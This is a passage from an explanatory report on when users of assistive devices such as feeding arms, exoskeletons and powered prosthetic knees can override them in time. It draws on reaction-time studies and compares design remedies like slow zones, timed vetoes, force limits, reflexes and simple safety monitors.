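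**A bystander is in the way.** A wheelchair stops for a pedestrian and its user pushes the joystick to keep going. This case challenges the authority premise, because authority over one's own body doesn't extend to a pedestrian's. The user keeps the right to stop or turn away, but not to drive into people. The wheelchair should limit speed and force rather than block all forward movement, because one that couldn't move forward whenever somebody was nearby would be useless in a crowded shop.

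A surgical robot is a more extreme case because the body at risk is never the user's. A surgeon's right to override the robot therefore has to come from the patient's consent and the surgeon's knowledge, not from authority over the surgeon's own body.

**The user may have asked in advance not to be obeyed.** The authority premise then conflicts with itself, because the same person has given two incompatible instructions. Kiener and Douglas describe a mild version, in which Maya finds warnings of an approaching seizure almost as incapacitating as the seizures, so she sets her implant to a "Stealth Mode" in which it intervenes without telling her. She has given up her veto over each pulse but very little of her authority, because she knows that the implant is there and what it does, and she can still end the arrangement.

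The question is harder if the patient's later self objects. In another of Kiener and Douglas's examples, Daniel discovers a setting on his implant that makes him profoundly calm, and he turns it up until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. Someone who saw this coming might ask doctors to lock the settings and ignore any later request to unlock them. For problems of this kind, Kiener and Douglas propose "meta-consent", in which the patient agrees before treatment starts to how the doctors should handle any later consent.

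An advance instruction like this deserves respect, since ignoring it would override the person who gave it. But someone has to judge whether the situation the user warned about has arrived. If the device does this, it needs a classifier for the state in which the user asked for his requests to be ignored, and the classifier could mistake an ordinary change of mind for that state. He would then be unable to correct the error, because the device would treat his objections as a symptom. An advance instruction can reasonably block a request for more stimulation, where a wrong refusal would deprive him of some calm. It should not block a request to stop unless stopping is itself dangerous, and even then he needs a way to reach a human who can reconsider.

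## When the device acts before the person can

A user can have every right to override a device and still be too slow to do it. Counting from the first sign of trouble, an override works only if all its steps together take less time than the harm does:

time to notice + time to decide + time to signal + device delay + stopping time < time until harm

The time budget is the time until harm minus the device delay and the stopping time. The user has to notice, decide and signal within it. After that, no signal can prevent the harm, even if the device has not touched anyone yet.

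### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a feeding arm is carrying a fork towards a woman's mouth. The tip is 10 cm from her face when it veers towards her eye at 25 cm/s, so it will arrive in 0.4 s (10 ÷ 25). If she and the arm together need 0.6 s to stop it, they will be 0.2 s too late, and the fork will hit her even though she noticed the error, made the right choice and pressed a working switch.

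The inequality also gives the highest speed at which she could have stopped the arm in time. An arm moving at speed v covers a distance d in d/v seconds, so if stopping it takes T seconds in total, v has to be less than d/T. Here d/T is 10/0.6, or about 17 cm/s. If the arm had veered when it was 20 cm away, the limit would have been about 33 cm/s.

This treats T as fixed, but a faster arm also takes longer to brake. If the 0.6 s covers only the delay before the brakes engage, and the brakes then slow the arm at a steady rate a, the arm travels vT + v²/2a before it stops. With a at 100 cm/s², the highest safe speed from 10 cm drops from 17 to about 15 cm/s. Braking matters more for faster machines because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A wheelchair moving at 1.5 m/s, with the same delay and braking rate, would roll 0.9 m before the brakes engaged and another 1.1 m afterwards.

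### How quickly people can stop a robot arm

The best match for this problem is research on factory robots that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health funded in the 1980s. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided a worker's reaction into perceiving the movement, deciding whether to press the emergency stop, and moving a hand to it. If these steps together take longer than the arm takes to reach the worker, the worker gets hurt.

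They estimated that perception takes 50 to 200 milliseconds (ms) in typical conditions, and longer if the arm is hard to see or the worker is busy with something else. For the hand movement, they used Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long people take to hit a target. It multiplies a constant of about 70 to 120 ms by log₂(D/S + 0.5), where D is the distance from the hand to the button and S is the button's size. Reaching a 5 cm button would take 190 to 320 ms from 30 cm away, but only 40 to 70 ms from 5 cm away. Moving the button closer could therefore save up to a quarter of a second, in which an arm moving at 25 cm/s travels about 6 cm.

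Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which a robot arm moved back and forth between two points and nine men hit a palm button whenever it overshot. They took about 400 ms to react when the arm moved at 15 cm/s, 310 ms at 25 cm/s and 250 ms at 45 cm/s, because a faster overshoot is easier to see. Cutting the arm's speed by two thirds, from 45 to 15 cm/s, therefore reduced the distance it overran by less than half, from 10.9 cm to 6 cm.

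With a response time of 310 ms, the woman with the fork could have stopped it with about 2 cm to spare. But the men in the pilot had practised, had nothing else to do, and were waiting for an overshoot that came three times in every 20 to 30 movements.

People who are not expecting an error take longer to react. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, describe a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which participants pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 s on average to let go of the button, even though they did not have to reach for anything. Times varied widely, and the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 s. Japanese guidelines recommended a speed of 14 cm/s for teaching a robot its movements, because a worker's face might be 20 to 30 cm away. At that speed, an arm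 covers almost 20 cm in 1.42 s. Helander and Karwan call the 25 cm/s limit in American and international standards of the time "clearly arbitrary".

The device's own delay ranges from negligible to longer than the user's. A switch wired straight to the motors adds very little delay, but a classifier has to collect data before it can categorise anything. In *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2017), a prosthetic leg's classifier worked on 160 ms of signals at a time, updated every 20 ms, and then took a majority vote over its recent decisions. A hip exoskeleton in *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* recognised a change of terrain 300 to 1,000 ms late on average. A user who overrides a device with a gesture or muscle signal may also wait this long if a classifier has to recognise it,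 so an override should bypass the classifier wherever possible.

### Users who need more time

People who use assistive devices may react more slowly than factory workers and students. Sugimoto's experiment included one participant whom the report lists only as "aged". Reactions generally slow with age, and an impairment can lengthen any of the three human terms. Someone with a prosthetic foot cannot feel what is under it, which delays noticing. Weakness, spasms or a tremor delay the signal. If a tremor doubled the constant in Fitts' law, reaching the 5 cm button from 30 cm away would take 380 to 650 ms. That could use up the woman's whole 0.4 s, even without the time she needs to see the fork veer.

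Input devices can add far more delay than that. Some people with a single switch use a scanning menu, which highlights the options one by one until they press the switch. If the menu has five options and highlights each for a second, the user waits 2.5 s on average for "stop" to be highlighted, and up to 5 s if they have just missed it. The table compares this illustrative case with the measured times. For each, it gives the highest speed at which an arm starting 10 cm away could move and still be stopped in time, ignoring braking.

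| Situation | Time | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an overshoot with a palm button (Helander and colleagues, average at 25 cm/s) | 0.31 s | 32 cm/s |
| Surprised, finger already on the control (Sugimoto's experiment in Helander and Karwan, average) | 0.53 s | 19 cm/s |
| The same experiment, mean plus two standard deviations | 1.42 s | 7 cm/s |
| Waiting for "stop" on a five-option scanning menu (illustrative average) | 2.5 s | 4 cm/s |

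At 4 cm/s, a spoon takes ten seconds to travel 40 cm from the bowl to the mouth. Few people would want to eat that slowly, but a faster spoon could arrive before the user can select "stop" from a scanning menu, so the menu is a poor place for the only stop command. Some researchers hope to gain time by detecting brain signals that precede a button press.

An impairment can also shorten the time until harm. In two small case series, both titled *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users*, researchers made six people with above-knee prostheses stumble while they walked in a safety harness. Of the 24 stumbles on the prosthetic side, 13 ended in a fall. Seven people without amputations stumbled 190 times on the same apparatus, at a higher walking speed, and never fell. In the companion series, which caused stumbles on the other side, only the two oldest participants fell every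 time. The researchers attribute this to age-related differences in muscle strength and control, although six people are too few to separate age from other factors. Software errors did not cause these falls, but the results suggest that tests on healthy volunteers overestimate a device's safety for two reasons. The volunteers react faster than many users, and they can recover from a disturbance that would make a user fall.

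### Why people notice late or not at all

All the measured times above come from people who were watching the arm. Someone who has eaten two hundred uneventful meals with a feeding arm is more likely to be watching television than the arm. Researchers use the term complacency for when people monitor automation less closely because it has worked well so far. Some of this complacency is sensible, even though the word sounds like a personal failing.

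Helander and colleagues modelled the decision to press the stop button with signal detection theory, which describes how people act on ambiguous evidence. A supervisor can err by missing a dangerous movement or by stopping a safe one. The best policy is to press only if what the supervisor sees is at least β times as likely to occur during a dangerous movement as during a safe one, where β = g(1 − p)/p, p is the proportion of movements that are dangerous, and g is the harm of a needless stop divided by the harm of a miss.

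If 1% of an arm's movements are dangerous, and missing a dangerous one is 20 times as bad as stopping a safe one, β is about 5. If engineers cut the dangerous share to 0.1%, β rises to about 50, so an ideal supervisor would want ten times stronger evidence before stopping the arm. Getting stronger evidence about a moving arm usually means waiting longer. The improved arm is safer overall, but its user will be slower to stop the errors that remain.

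Real people adjust less than this. Helander and colleagues note that people's thresholds tend to be less extreme than the optimal ones, and that pressure to "keep the line moving" can make workers too reluctant to press stop. A user at home might feel similar pressure if a carer has to come and restart the arm each time it stops.

People also misjudge how much time they have. Helander and Karwan describe experiments by Nagamachi in which students chose how close they thought they could safely stand to an approaching robot arm. When the arm moved at 46 cm/s, the median distance was 19.5 cm, which the arm would cross in about 0.42 s. At 14 cm/s, the median was 1.3 cm, which it would cross in 0.09 s. The students had less time to react to the slower arm because they stood so much closer to it.

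In another experiment, a robot dropped a part and paused, and students rated how hazardous it would be to pick the part up. They judged pauses of three or four seconds completely safe at every speed, but Nagamachi thought even these would be unsafe in real life. Helander and Karwan suspect that the laboratory setting encouraged these answers, which is plausible. But they also report that operators find it hard to tell why a robot has stopped. It may have finished or broken down, or it may be waiting for some condition before it moves again. A feeding arm that pauses near someone's face is ambiguous in the same way.

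A user who looks up in time still has to work out what the device is doing. Judging by the 1999 experiment on levels of automation, this is probably harder for someone who has not been carrying out the task, and it uses up some of the time available to intervene. Reaction times measured in people who are waiting for an error are therefore a lower limit, and designers should not use them as the expected value.

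### An exoskeleton that has to act first

Designers can often slow a device until its user can keep up. The feeding arm, for example, would still deliver soup if slowed to 10 cm/s. But some devices help only if they act faster than their users can.

The clearest evidence comes from *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance* (Beck, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023). Ten healthy young adults wearing motorised boots stood on a platform with their arms crossed and a harness to catch them. The platform then jerked backwards, pulling their feet back and tipping them forwards. They failed a trial if they fell, took a step or moved their arms from their body. The researchers varied how far the platform moved to find each person's balance threshold, the distance at which that person failed half the time.

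On each trial, in random order, the boots gave almost no torque (turning force at the ankle), an early pulse that pushed the toes down, or the same pulse later. The pulse rose to 30 newton-metres in 50 ms and faded over the next 150 ms. The early pulse began about 68 ms after the platform moved, and the late one at about 171 ms. The wearer's own response came in between. The main calf muscle for this movement became active at about 101 ms, and the researchers estimate that the ankle began to produce a corrective force at about 130 ms.

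The early pulse raised the balance threshold by 9%. The average threshold without help was 23.3 cm, so the increase was about 2 cm of platform movement. The late pulse made no statistically significant difference (P = 0.128). Beck and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a late pulse would reinforce the wearer's natural response, while an early one might interfere with it.

The early pulse worked because it acted while the body was still starting to tip. By 150 ms, it had moved the point where the wearer's weight pressed on the ground 3.5 cm further forwards than without help, which reduced the peak speed of the body's sway by 17%. With the late pulse, the total torque at the ankle rose by 17%, but the wearer's own contribution was 30% lower. The early pulse also interfered less than the researchers had feared, reducing initial calf muscle activity by only 18%.

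The analysis covered nine people, after the researchers excluded one who crouched in anticipation, so the late pulse may have had a benefit too small to detect. The participants were also young, healthy and standing still. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. In those studies, fast torque helped people who had to step to regain their balance, and torque at the body's own speed did not help people whose balance the researchers disturbed during walking.

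Requiring the wearer's approval would eliminate the benefit, because the boots could not apply torque until the wearer had felt the platform move and pressed something. The men in the robot-arm pilot took at least 250 ms to press a button even when they were waiting to press it, and a torque pulse at 171 ms was already too late.

A veto would do no better, because the early pulse starts at 68 ms and lasts 200 ms, so it ends at about 270 ms, roughly when the wearer could first press stop. If the boots mistook a lurching bus for a fall, the wearer could not cancel the push. The wearer's choice comes earlier, when deciding whether to switch the function on and within what limits.

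Some artificial knees also respond to a stumble by themselves, since it would make no sense to ask the user for permission mid-stumble. *A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* (2026) tested a powered knee that could lift the foot when it caught on an obstacle early in its swing. Users could generally coordinate with this response, and the knee did not buckle, whereas passive knees had in earlier studies. However, it did not always free the foot.

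Speed is an easy excuse for leaving out an override, so a manufacturer who uses it should have to show that the benefit disappears when the device acts only as fast as a person can. Beck and colleagues showed this by delivering the same pulse 100 ms later. A feeding arm would fail this test because a half-second delay would not make it less useful.

### When a prosthetic leg misreads a step

Every push from the boots in Beck's experiment was correct. A powered prosthetic leg acts just as quickly, but it relies on a classifier's prediction of what the user is doing, which is sometimes wrong. The user cannot correct a wrong prediction before the foot lands, so the main concern is how much harm it causes.

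Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang tested this by programming a powered knee to make mistakes. According to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014), they recruited five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations. The knee made four types of classification error, which lasted different lengths of time and came at different phases of the step. The researchers measured the participants' balance and asked how stable they felt.

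Some of the errors were too minor for the participants to notice, particularly if they were short or came when there was no weight on the leg. The effect on balance also depended on how much the error changed the mechanical work at the knee, which is the joint's torque multiplied by the speed at which it turns, added up over time.

Mechanical work helps explain why an error can be harmless. A short error ends before it can greatly change the work the knee does. While the foot is in the air, the knee can briefly be too stiff or too loose without letting the user's body drop. Two activities may also require similar behaviour at a particular point in the step, so confusing them hardly changes what the knee does. Errors cause trouble when the knee gives way or pushes under the user's full weight.

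Zhang and colleagues proposed evaluating classifiers by their "critical errors", the ones that affect safe and confident use. This is better than counting all errors equally, because a less accurate classifier can be safer. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 5% of steps and a tenth of its errors are critical, while another is wrong on 2% but half of its errors are critical. The first makes a critical error on 0.5% of steps and the second on 1%.

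Switching modes too early or too late is also an error, even if the classifier picks the right activity. In *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) had seven people, two of them amputees, walk on and off an 8-degree ramp while the knee changed modes at one of ten points in the two strides around the transition. Each person made 120 transitions. Nobody had to stop, but some timings made participants unstable. Each type of transition had a window of three or four phases of the step in which the switch caused nobody trouble. For the able-bodied participants, this window ran from the end of the last step on the old surface to the first contact with the new one.

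The window gives a classifier some leeway, but it also limits when the user can safely switch modes. Someone who notices that the leg is in the wrong mode and switches it by hand may do so outside the window and upset their balance as much as the original error would have. Carrying out the command instantly could be more dangerous than delaying it until the next safe phase.

More recently, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how unstable control faults feel to amputees. In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, seven people with above-knee amputations used a powered knee that bent or straightened wrongly for 200 ms as they shifted weight onto the leg or while it bore their full weight. They rated about half of the faults as causing no instability and half as causing some. On average, each person reported about 29 faults that caused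 significant instability and were difficult to recover from. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the faults to produce the full range of ratings, so these proportions do not reflect natural rates. Participants also rated the same fault differently at different times, partly because they kept changing how they recovered from it.

A 200 ms fault in a prosthetic leg is over before even an alert person could press an off switch, so the user depends on the body's own recovery, such as a quick movement of the other hip. Users can often feel an error clearly and still have no time to intervene. In the 2015 experiment, every change of mode that pushed the body's motion outside its normal range also felt unstable to the participant, as did some that did not.

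### How often the classifiers are wrong

*Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan, 2025) reports a test of a classifier with five people whose prosthetic legs attach directly to the thigh bone. The participants walked a course with level ground, stairs and a ramp while sensors recorded muscle activity, movement and the force under the heel. The classifier failed to predict 5.7% of changes from one surface to another when tested on data from the session used to train it, and 11.6% when it ran in real time later the same day. For individual participants, the average error ranged from 1.2% to 23%.

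These errors could not trip anyone, because the participants were wearing their own passive legs and only the experimenter saw the predictions. The error rate therefore doesn't show how many of them would have been critical. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* notes that errors at changes of surface can be especially destabilising, for instance at the top of a staircase, whereas errors during steady walking are harder to anticipate and more frustrating.

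Other recent figures look better, partly because they come from easier tasks. In *Level-Ground and Stair Adaptation for Hip Exoskeletons* (2025), a hip exoskeleton correctly predicted 92% to 96% of changes between level ground and stairs, depending on the type of change. In *A Single-Source Dual-Drive Flexible Knee Assistive Exoskeleton for Elderly Daily Locomotion* (2026), a knee exoskeleton for older people recognised the wearer's activity with 98.9% accuracy, but only during steady movement.

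High accuracy in a laboratory may also be hard to reproduce at home. *A Deep Learning Framework With Domain Generalization and Few-Shot Learning* (2025) points out that such accuracy has depended on properly labelled training data from each user. *Integrated Multi-Terrain Locomotion Recognition and Knee-Exoskeleton Assistance for Load Carrying* (2026) adds that accuracy on recorded data does not establish that a whole assistance system works, since the classifier's output can fluctuate from one moment to the next. In a powered knee, such a fluctuation could change the torque while the user's weight is on the leg.

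## Ways to keep the user in charge of a fast device

When a user is too slow to stop a device, its designers can give the user more time or less to do. They can give more time by slowing the device or making it wait for permission. They can leave less to do by having the user set limits beforehand, so that some decisions are already made. Most remedies make the device slower or require more of the user's attention, and some do not work for the people who need the device most.

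### Slowing down near the body

A slower device takes longer to cause harm and stops in a shorter distance, but a feeding arm can move quickly from the bowl and slow down only for the last part of the trip. Consider a woman who stops the arm with a scanning menu. At a constant 4 cm/s, each 40 cm trip would take 10 s. If the arm covers the first 30 cm at 25 cm/s and the last 10 cm at 4 cm/s, the trip takes 3.7 s. Halving the final speed would allow for her longest wait for the stop option, 5 s, and the trip would still take only 6.2 s.

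Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robot that lets users choose how fast it moves near the mouth and how far away it stops. Five people with motor impairments and a co-author with quadriplegia each ate a meal with it in an office, conference room or cafeteria. Their median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Caution near the mouth explains only part of the difference, because the robot also spent a lot of time picking up food and computing its next movement.

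People who rely on others to feed them may not mind a slow robot. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) tested one that took about 40 s per cycle. Participants with motor impairments were satisfied with its speed on average, although one of them, Henry Evans, wanted it faster. Able-bodied participants were neutral.

A slow zone around the face works only if the robot can locate the face. Nanavati's co-author later used the robot at home for ten meals over five days, and in some lighting its face detection was so unreliable that he didn't want the robot "nearing my eyes" by itself. Once, reflections from his forehead caused false detections until a caregiver put a cap on his head. Slowing the arm anywhere a head could plausibly be would be safer, but the meal would take longer.

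Slowing down on request also has a limit. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that pulled a sleeve over a person's arm and slowed down whenever the person reported pain. In two of three trials, the robot reached its minimum speed and had to abandon the task. A sleeve that is too tight hurts at any speed. Some devices, like the balance-assisting boots, are useless if they slow down at all.

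### Asking first, or allowing time for a veto

A slow answer only delays the movement when a device waits for approval, but under a timed veto it counts as a yes. Suppose the arm sounds a tone and moves three seconds later. If the woman with the scanning menu takes one second to notice the tone and decide, she has two seconds left, and the menu makes her wait between zero and five seconds. She will stop the arm in time on only 40% of attempts. The countdown would have to last at least six seconds for her to stop the arm reliably, and she would have to wait that long before every movement she wanted.

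Distraction affects the two designs differently. Suppose again that the arm makes 300 movements a day, three of them unwanted, and that its user misses one prompt in five. With approval, about 59 wanted movements a day have to wait until she notices. With a timed veto, no wanted movements wait for her, but an unwanted one goes ahead about three times every five days. The veto is therefore better only if an unwanted movement is less than 99 times as bad as a delay. That threshold depends on how often the arm is wrong, not on how distracted she is, because missing more prompts increases both problems by the same proportion. A veto might therefore suit movements whose worst error is a spoonful of cold soup, but not movements that could put a fork in her eye.

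This leaves out the effort of answering. The user has to say yes 297 times to approve the wanted movements, but only has to say no three times to veto the unwanted ones. Someone who says yes that often may stop checking what they are approving, and then requiring approval protects them no better than treating their silence as consent.

No experiment in this report compares approval with a timed veto. The closest is *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), which studied when a feeding robot should bring the next bite. Fifteen young adults without impairments ate three bites with each of three methods, both alone and while talking with a researcher, and the order of the two settings varied. In the approval method, they turned towards a camera on the robot's arm and opened their mouths when they wanted a bite. The second method fed them every 45 seconds, whatever they were doing.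 The third used a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat, and paused the robot when the wearer chewed, talked or moved their head a lot.

| Method | Found the timing appropriate when alone | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Open mouth to approve | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Wearable sensors | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

During conversation, participants found the sensors significantly less distracting than opening their mouths and felt about equally in control. So having to give approval becomes a nuisance when people are busy, which gives designers a reason to drop it. But the sensors have the same weakness as a timed veto, because the robot keeps approaching if the user is still and silent, and it would treat someone who freezes in alarm as ready to eat.

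Nanavati and colleagues found that people who used voice control or a mouth joystick could not respond to the robot while chewing or talking, which accounted for some of the largest differences in meal speed. Their robot waits for the user by default but can be set to continue automatically, so each user can decide which steps require confirmation.

An approval design also assumes that the device stays still while it waits, which is no longer safe to assume for robots that run on vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that one such model completed its usual task 6.5% of the time when the instruction was blank, and cautions that this number alone doesn't show how much the robot moved. The paper argues that robots should hold still by default. An approval button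 for such a model should control the power for movement, not just the instruction text.

### Pausing first and asking afterwards

A device can also take the urgent step by itself and leave the rest to the user. In the dressing experiment, Rafiq and colleagues' robot paused when the force on the sleeve exceeded 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.6 kg. It then either asked the user to free the garment or backed up and tried another path. Two healthy members of the research group took part, and the researchers trapped the fabric on purpose.

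| What the robot did | Trials | Severe snags | Resolved | Average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the user | 12 | 31 | 25 | 6.98 s |
| Adjusted itself | 9 | 23 | 20 | 7.42 s |

The user cancelled the dressing after the other six snags in the first group, and the robot timed out on the other three in the second group. In three more trials, the robot neither monitored force nor asked for help. Forces peaked between 50 and 60 N, and all three trials ended when the participant pressed the emergency stop.

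Rafiq and colleagues conclude that people are still needed for complicated snags. That is plausible, but their results don't show it. The robot freed 87% of its snags and the users freed 81% of theirs, but the study had only two participants and the snags were staged, so the difference is weak evidence that either is better.

In one logged incident, the dressing robot paused about 5 milliseconds (ms) after the force crossed the threshold, and the user confirmed a fix about five seconds after the robot asked. No person could have reacted fast enough to trigger that pause. Because the robot pauses automatically, the user doesn't have to notice the problem, decide what to do and signal the robot before harm occurs, and can choose a fix without being rushed. This works for dressing because a half-dressed person can wait. However, participants communicated with the robot by text, which would be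 awkward for someone with one arm in a sleeve and the other weakened by a stroke.

### Limits the user sets in advance

A speed limit delays harm, while a limit on force, region or dose reduces the harm itself and so protects even a user who notices nothing. If a brain stimulator raises its output over several nights, a ceiling on the output works while the patient is asleep, but a limit on each night's increase would still let the total climb indefinitely.

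*Design and Development of an Upper Limb Rehabilitative Robot with Dual Functionality* (Islam, Assad-Uz-Zaman and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to limit an arm exoskeleton. Its metal parts can block each other at the end of the safe range, its electronics can cap the current and voltage to the motors, and its software can cap range, speed, force and torque. Anyone with access to the exoskeleton's control screen can change the software limits. A metal stop can't be changed from a menu and still works when the software crashes, so it makes sense to use metal for limits that should never move and software for limits that depend on how the user is doing that day.

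People want different limits. In *WAFFLE*, the software predicts how many seconds remain until the user's next bite, and the robot advances when the prediction falls below a threshold that the user can choose. Two people with motor impairments tried this at home. One chose the most cautious of five levels and the other the most assertive, and both said the timing was right when they ate alone. (The cautious one never tried another level, so he might have liked those too.)

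Some newer systems let users set limits that are harder to interpret. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes a robot that starts acting before the user has finished a spoken request, with an error rate that the user sets. At a 5% error rate and 40 requests a day, the robot could still make two wrong movements a day. Reaching for the wrong cup and knocking over a hot one each count as one error, so a user would need a separate limit for anything hot.

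*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding system that uses a language model to turn spoken or written preferences into changes in the robot's behaviour. This helps people who find settings menus difficult, but the system could turn "not so close" into 5 cm or 15 cm. The robot should state the distance it has chosen and demonstrate it with an empty fork. Nanavati and colleagues' settings menu allowed this kind of test, and their home user tried movements repeatedly until he found a resting position that kept the arm clear of his computer.

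The main weakness of an advance limit is that the user has to foresee the problem. Someone who set a comfortable approach speed on Monday may need a slower one on Thursday because of a sore tooth she did not expect.

### Motors weak enough to overpower

If a motor yields when its user pushes back, the user doesn't have to find a switch, and no classifier has to recognise the command. This shortens both the time the user takes to signal and the time the device takes to respond. Many people also push back without thinking about it.

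But a motor can't be weak if it has to supply strength. Suppose a man's arm weighs 3.5 kg and its centre of mass is 30 cm from the shoulder. Holding it out straight takes about 10 newton-metres of torque, so an exoskeleton that holds it up for him needs at least that much. A man weak enough to need that help probably couldn't overpower the motor. A powered knee has the same problem on a larger scale. The one in *A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* can produce about 85 newton-metres, and with a much weaker motor it might buckle under its user.

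The usual way to let a user physically override a fast device is to have it sense the user's push and give way, so that a touch is enough. Nanavati and colleagues' robot aborts its movement at 1 N (roughly the weight of a small apple) as it approaches the face and at 4 N during most other movements, but allows 50 N for stabbing food. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) used a limit of 3 N in tests with 11 able-bodied people. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), the fork's mount could also break away from the gripper under too much force, although this never happened. Such a mount is a good backup because it needs no software.

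A force limit does nothing until contact, which is too late if a feeding robot's fork is heading for an eye. It also doesn't help someone who cannot push against the device. A limit that suits healthy people may also be wrong for the intended users. Rafiq and colleagues based their 35 N threshold on trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who were imitating the postures of stroke patients. They say that real use will require different thresholds for different groups. This seems essential, because a stiff or painful shoulder could be injured well below 35 N.

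### Reflexes that act before the user does

When a device has to act before its user can respond, the user can still decide whether to have the reflex switched on, and can take over once they have caught up. The device can then start without waiting for the user to react, but the user cannot correct a mistake during its first few hundred milliseconds.

*Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) examines how it feels to have a robotic reflex assist one's grip. A body-powered prosthetic hand has no motor. The wearer closes it by moving the opposite shoulder, which pulls a cable. Twenty people without limb loss used a desktop version with a shoulder harness to grip an on-screen object, which suddenly began to fall. In seven conditions, a robotic reflex closed the gripper after a delay of between 0 and 600 ms. An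 eighth condition had no reflex. The reflex was strong enough on its own to stop the object, but the software added it to the user's own movement, so the user could cancel some or all of it.

Participants took a median of 380 ms to react without help. When the gripper's reflex was immediate, it stopped the object 25 cm sooner on average than they did alone. This benefit shrank to 2.5 cm at a delay of 500 ms and disappeared at 600 ms. Participants' sense of agency, measured with four questions about who was controlling the gripper, was lowest with the fastest reflexes. It seemed to peak at delays of 400 to 500 ms, when the reflex coincided with the person's own reaction, but even then it was lower than with no reflex.

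Davis and colleagues suggest timing the reflex to match the user's reaction, which would improve performance with little loss of agency. This is attractive for a device that has time to wait, but a falling glass would drop too far during the delay. The object on the screen fell at no more than 50 cm/s and was infinitely long, so it could never leave the gripper. In free fall, a real object drops about 78 cm in 400 ms, roughly the height of a table. For a full glass, most people would probably prefer the immediate reflex and accept that it doesn't feel like their own. They might choose differently for a soft toy, so it would be sensible to let users set the delay.

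The ability to cancel the reflex also had a drawback. Some objects still fell more than 20 cm with the reflex's help, and the researchers suspect that participants sometimes worked against it unintentionally.

A real prosthetic leg gives its user less opportunity to cancel. The powered knee in the stumble-recovery study monitors the leg for 20 ms after the foot hits an obstacle, then either lifts the foot over it or puts the foot down early. The fastest reflexes in a stumble take about 60 ms and a voluntary response takes more than 160 ms, so the knee always selects its response before the user can react. Researchers tested it with three above-knee prosthesis users, who walked on a treadmill in a harness and stumbled 69 times on a steel block put in their path. The knee detected every stumble and raised no false alarms. The researchers also compared it with a version that always put the foot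 down.

| Recovered from stumbles early in the swing | Knee chooses to lift or lower | Knee always lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Participant 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Participant 3 | 62.5% | 0% |

The knee that could choose helped one person a great deal, did not change another's recovery rate, and may have made the third do worse. All three used the simpler version first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

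The second participant's results are the most relevant to override. Seven times, she abandoned a lift after the knee had begun to raise her foot, and tried to put the foot down. Four of these attempts ended in a fall or with the harness supporting her. The third participant did the same twice and failed both times. The knee was following a movement planned by elapsed time, so it carried on when the user's thigh changed direction. It is unclear whether the participants changed course deliberately or by reflex, so these may not count as attempted overrides. Either way, the device didn't adapt to the change.

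The researchers propose linking the knee's angle to the thigh's, so that the knee straightens again if the user stops lifting. They haven't tested this, but it is the right kind of solution because the reflex can start without the user's permission and the user can end it as quickly as they can move the leg.

### A simple monitor with a trusted fallback

Software that recognises faces or interprets speech is too complicated for anyone to check exhaustively. A separate monitor can be much simpler because it only has to detect a few dangerous conditions and then hand control to a basic controller that engineers understand well. In those conditions, the device can respond without waiting for the user to notice and decide.

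Nanavati and colleagues' robot has a monitor that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. The arm halts if it receives no "all clear" from the monitor for half a second. This stops the arm even if the monitor itself crashes, which would otherwise leave the user with an emergency stop that doesn't work. But if the monitor crashed while an arm was moving a fork toward the user's face at 25 cm/s, the arm could travel 12.5 cm before it began to stop, so the timeout should be shorter near the body.

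The user's stop command should also take a simple route through the system. *VoiceGuard* (2026) describes a voice-controlled wheelchair arm that uses a language model to interpret requests. Its software checks the model's output before the arm moves. Interpreting a request requires a network connection, but the device processes the word "stop" locally, and in tests the command halted the arm every time. The testers were lab members, who presumably spoke clearly and knew which word to use. A study with wheelchair users is awaiting ethical review.

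Another kind of check blocks actions that the device is unsure about. In *When to Act* (2026), assistance starts only when the software's confidence rises above one threshold and ends only when it falls below a lower one, which prevents the assistance from switching on and off rapidly. The evaluation used recordings of 32 people in kitchens, so no one received actual help. Even if the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, one in ten actions at 90% confidence will be wrong.

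These monitors can measure force, position, connection and confidence, but not whether the user still wants the device to continue. A monitor is therefore a protective function and can't replace an override, although it can keep one working. Monitors also add false alarms, and a device that keeps falling back to its basic mode may be little better than one that has only that mode.

### Reversible actions

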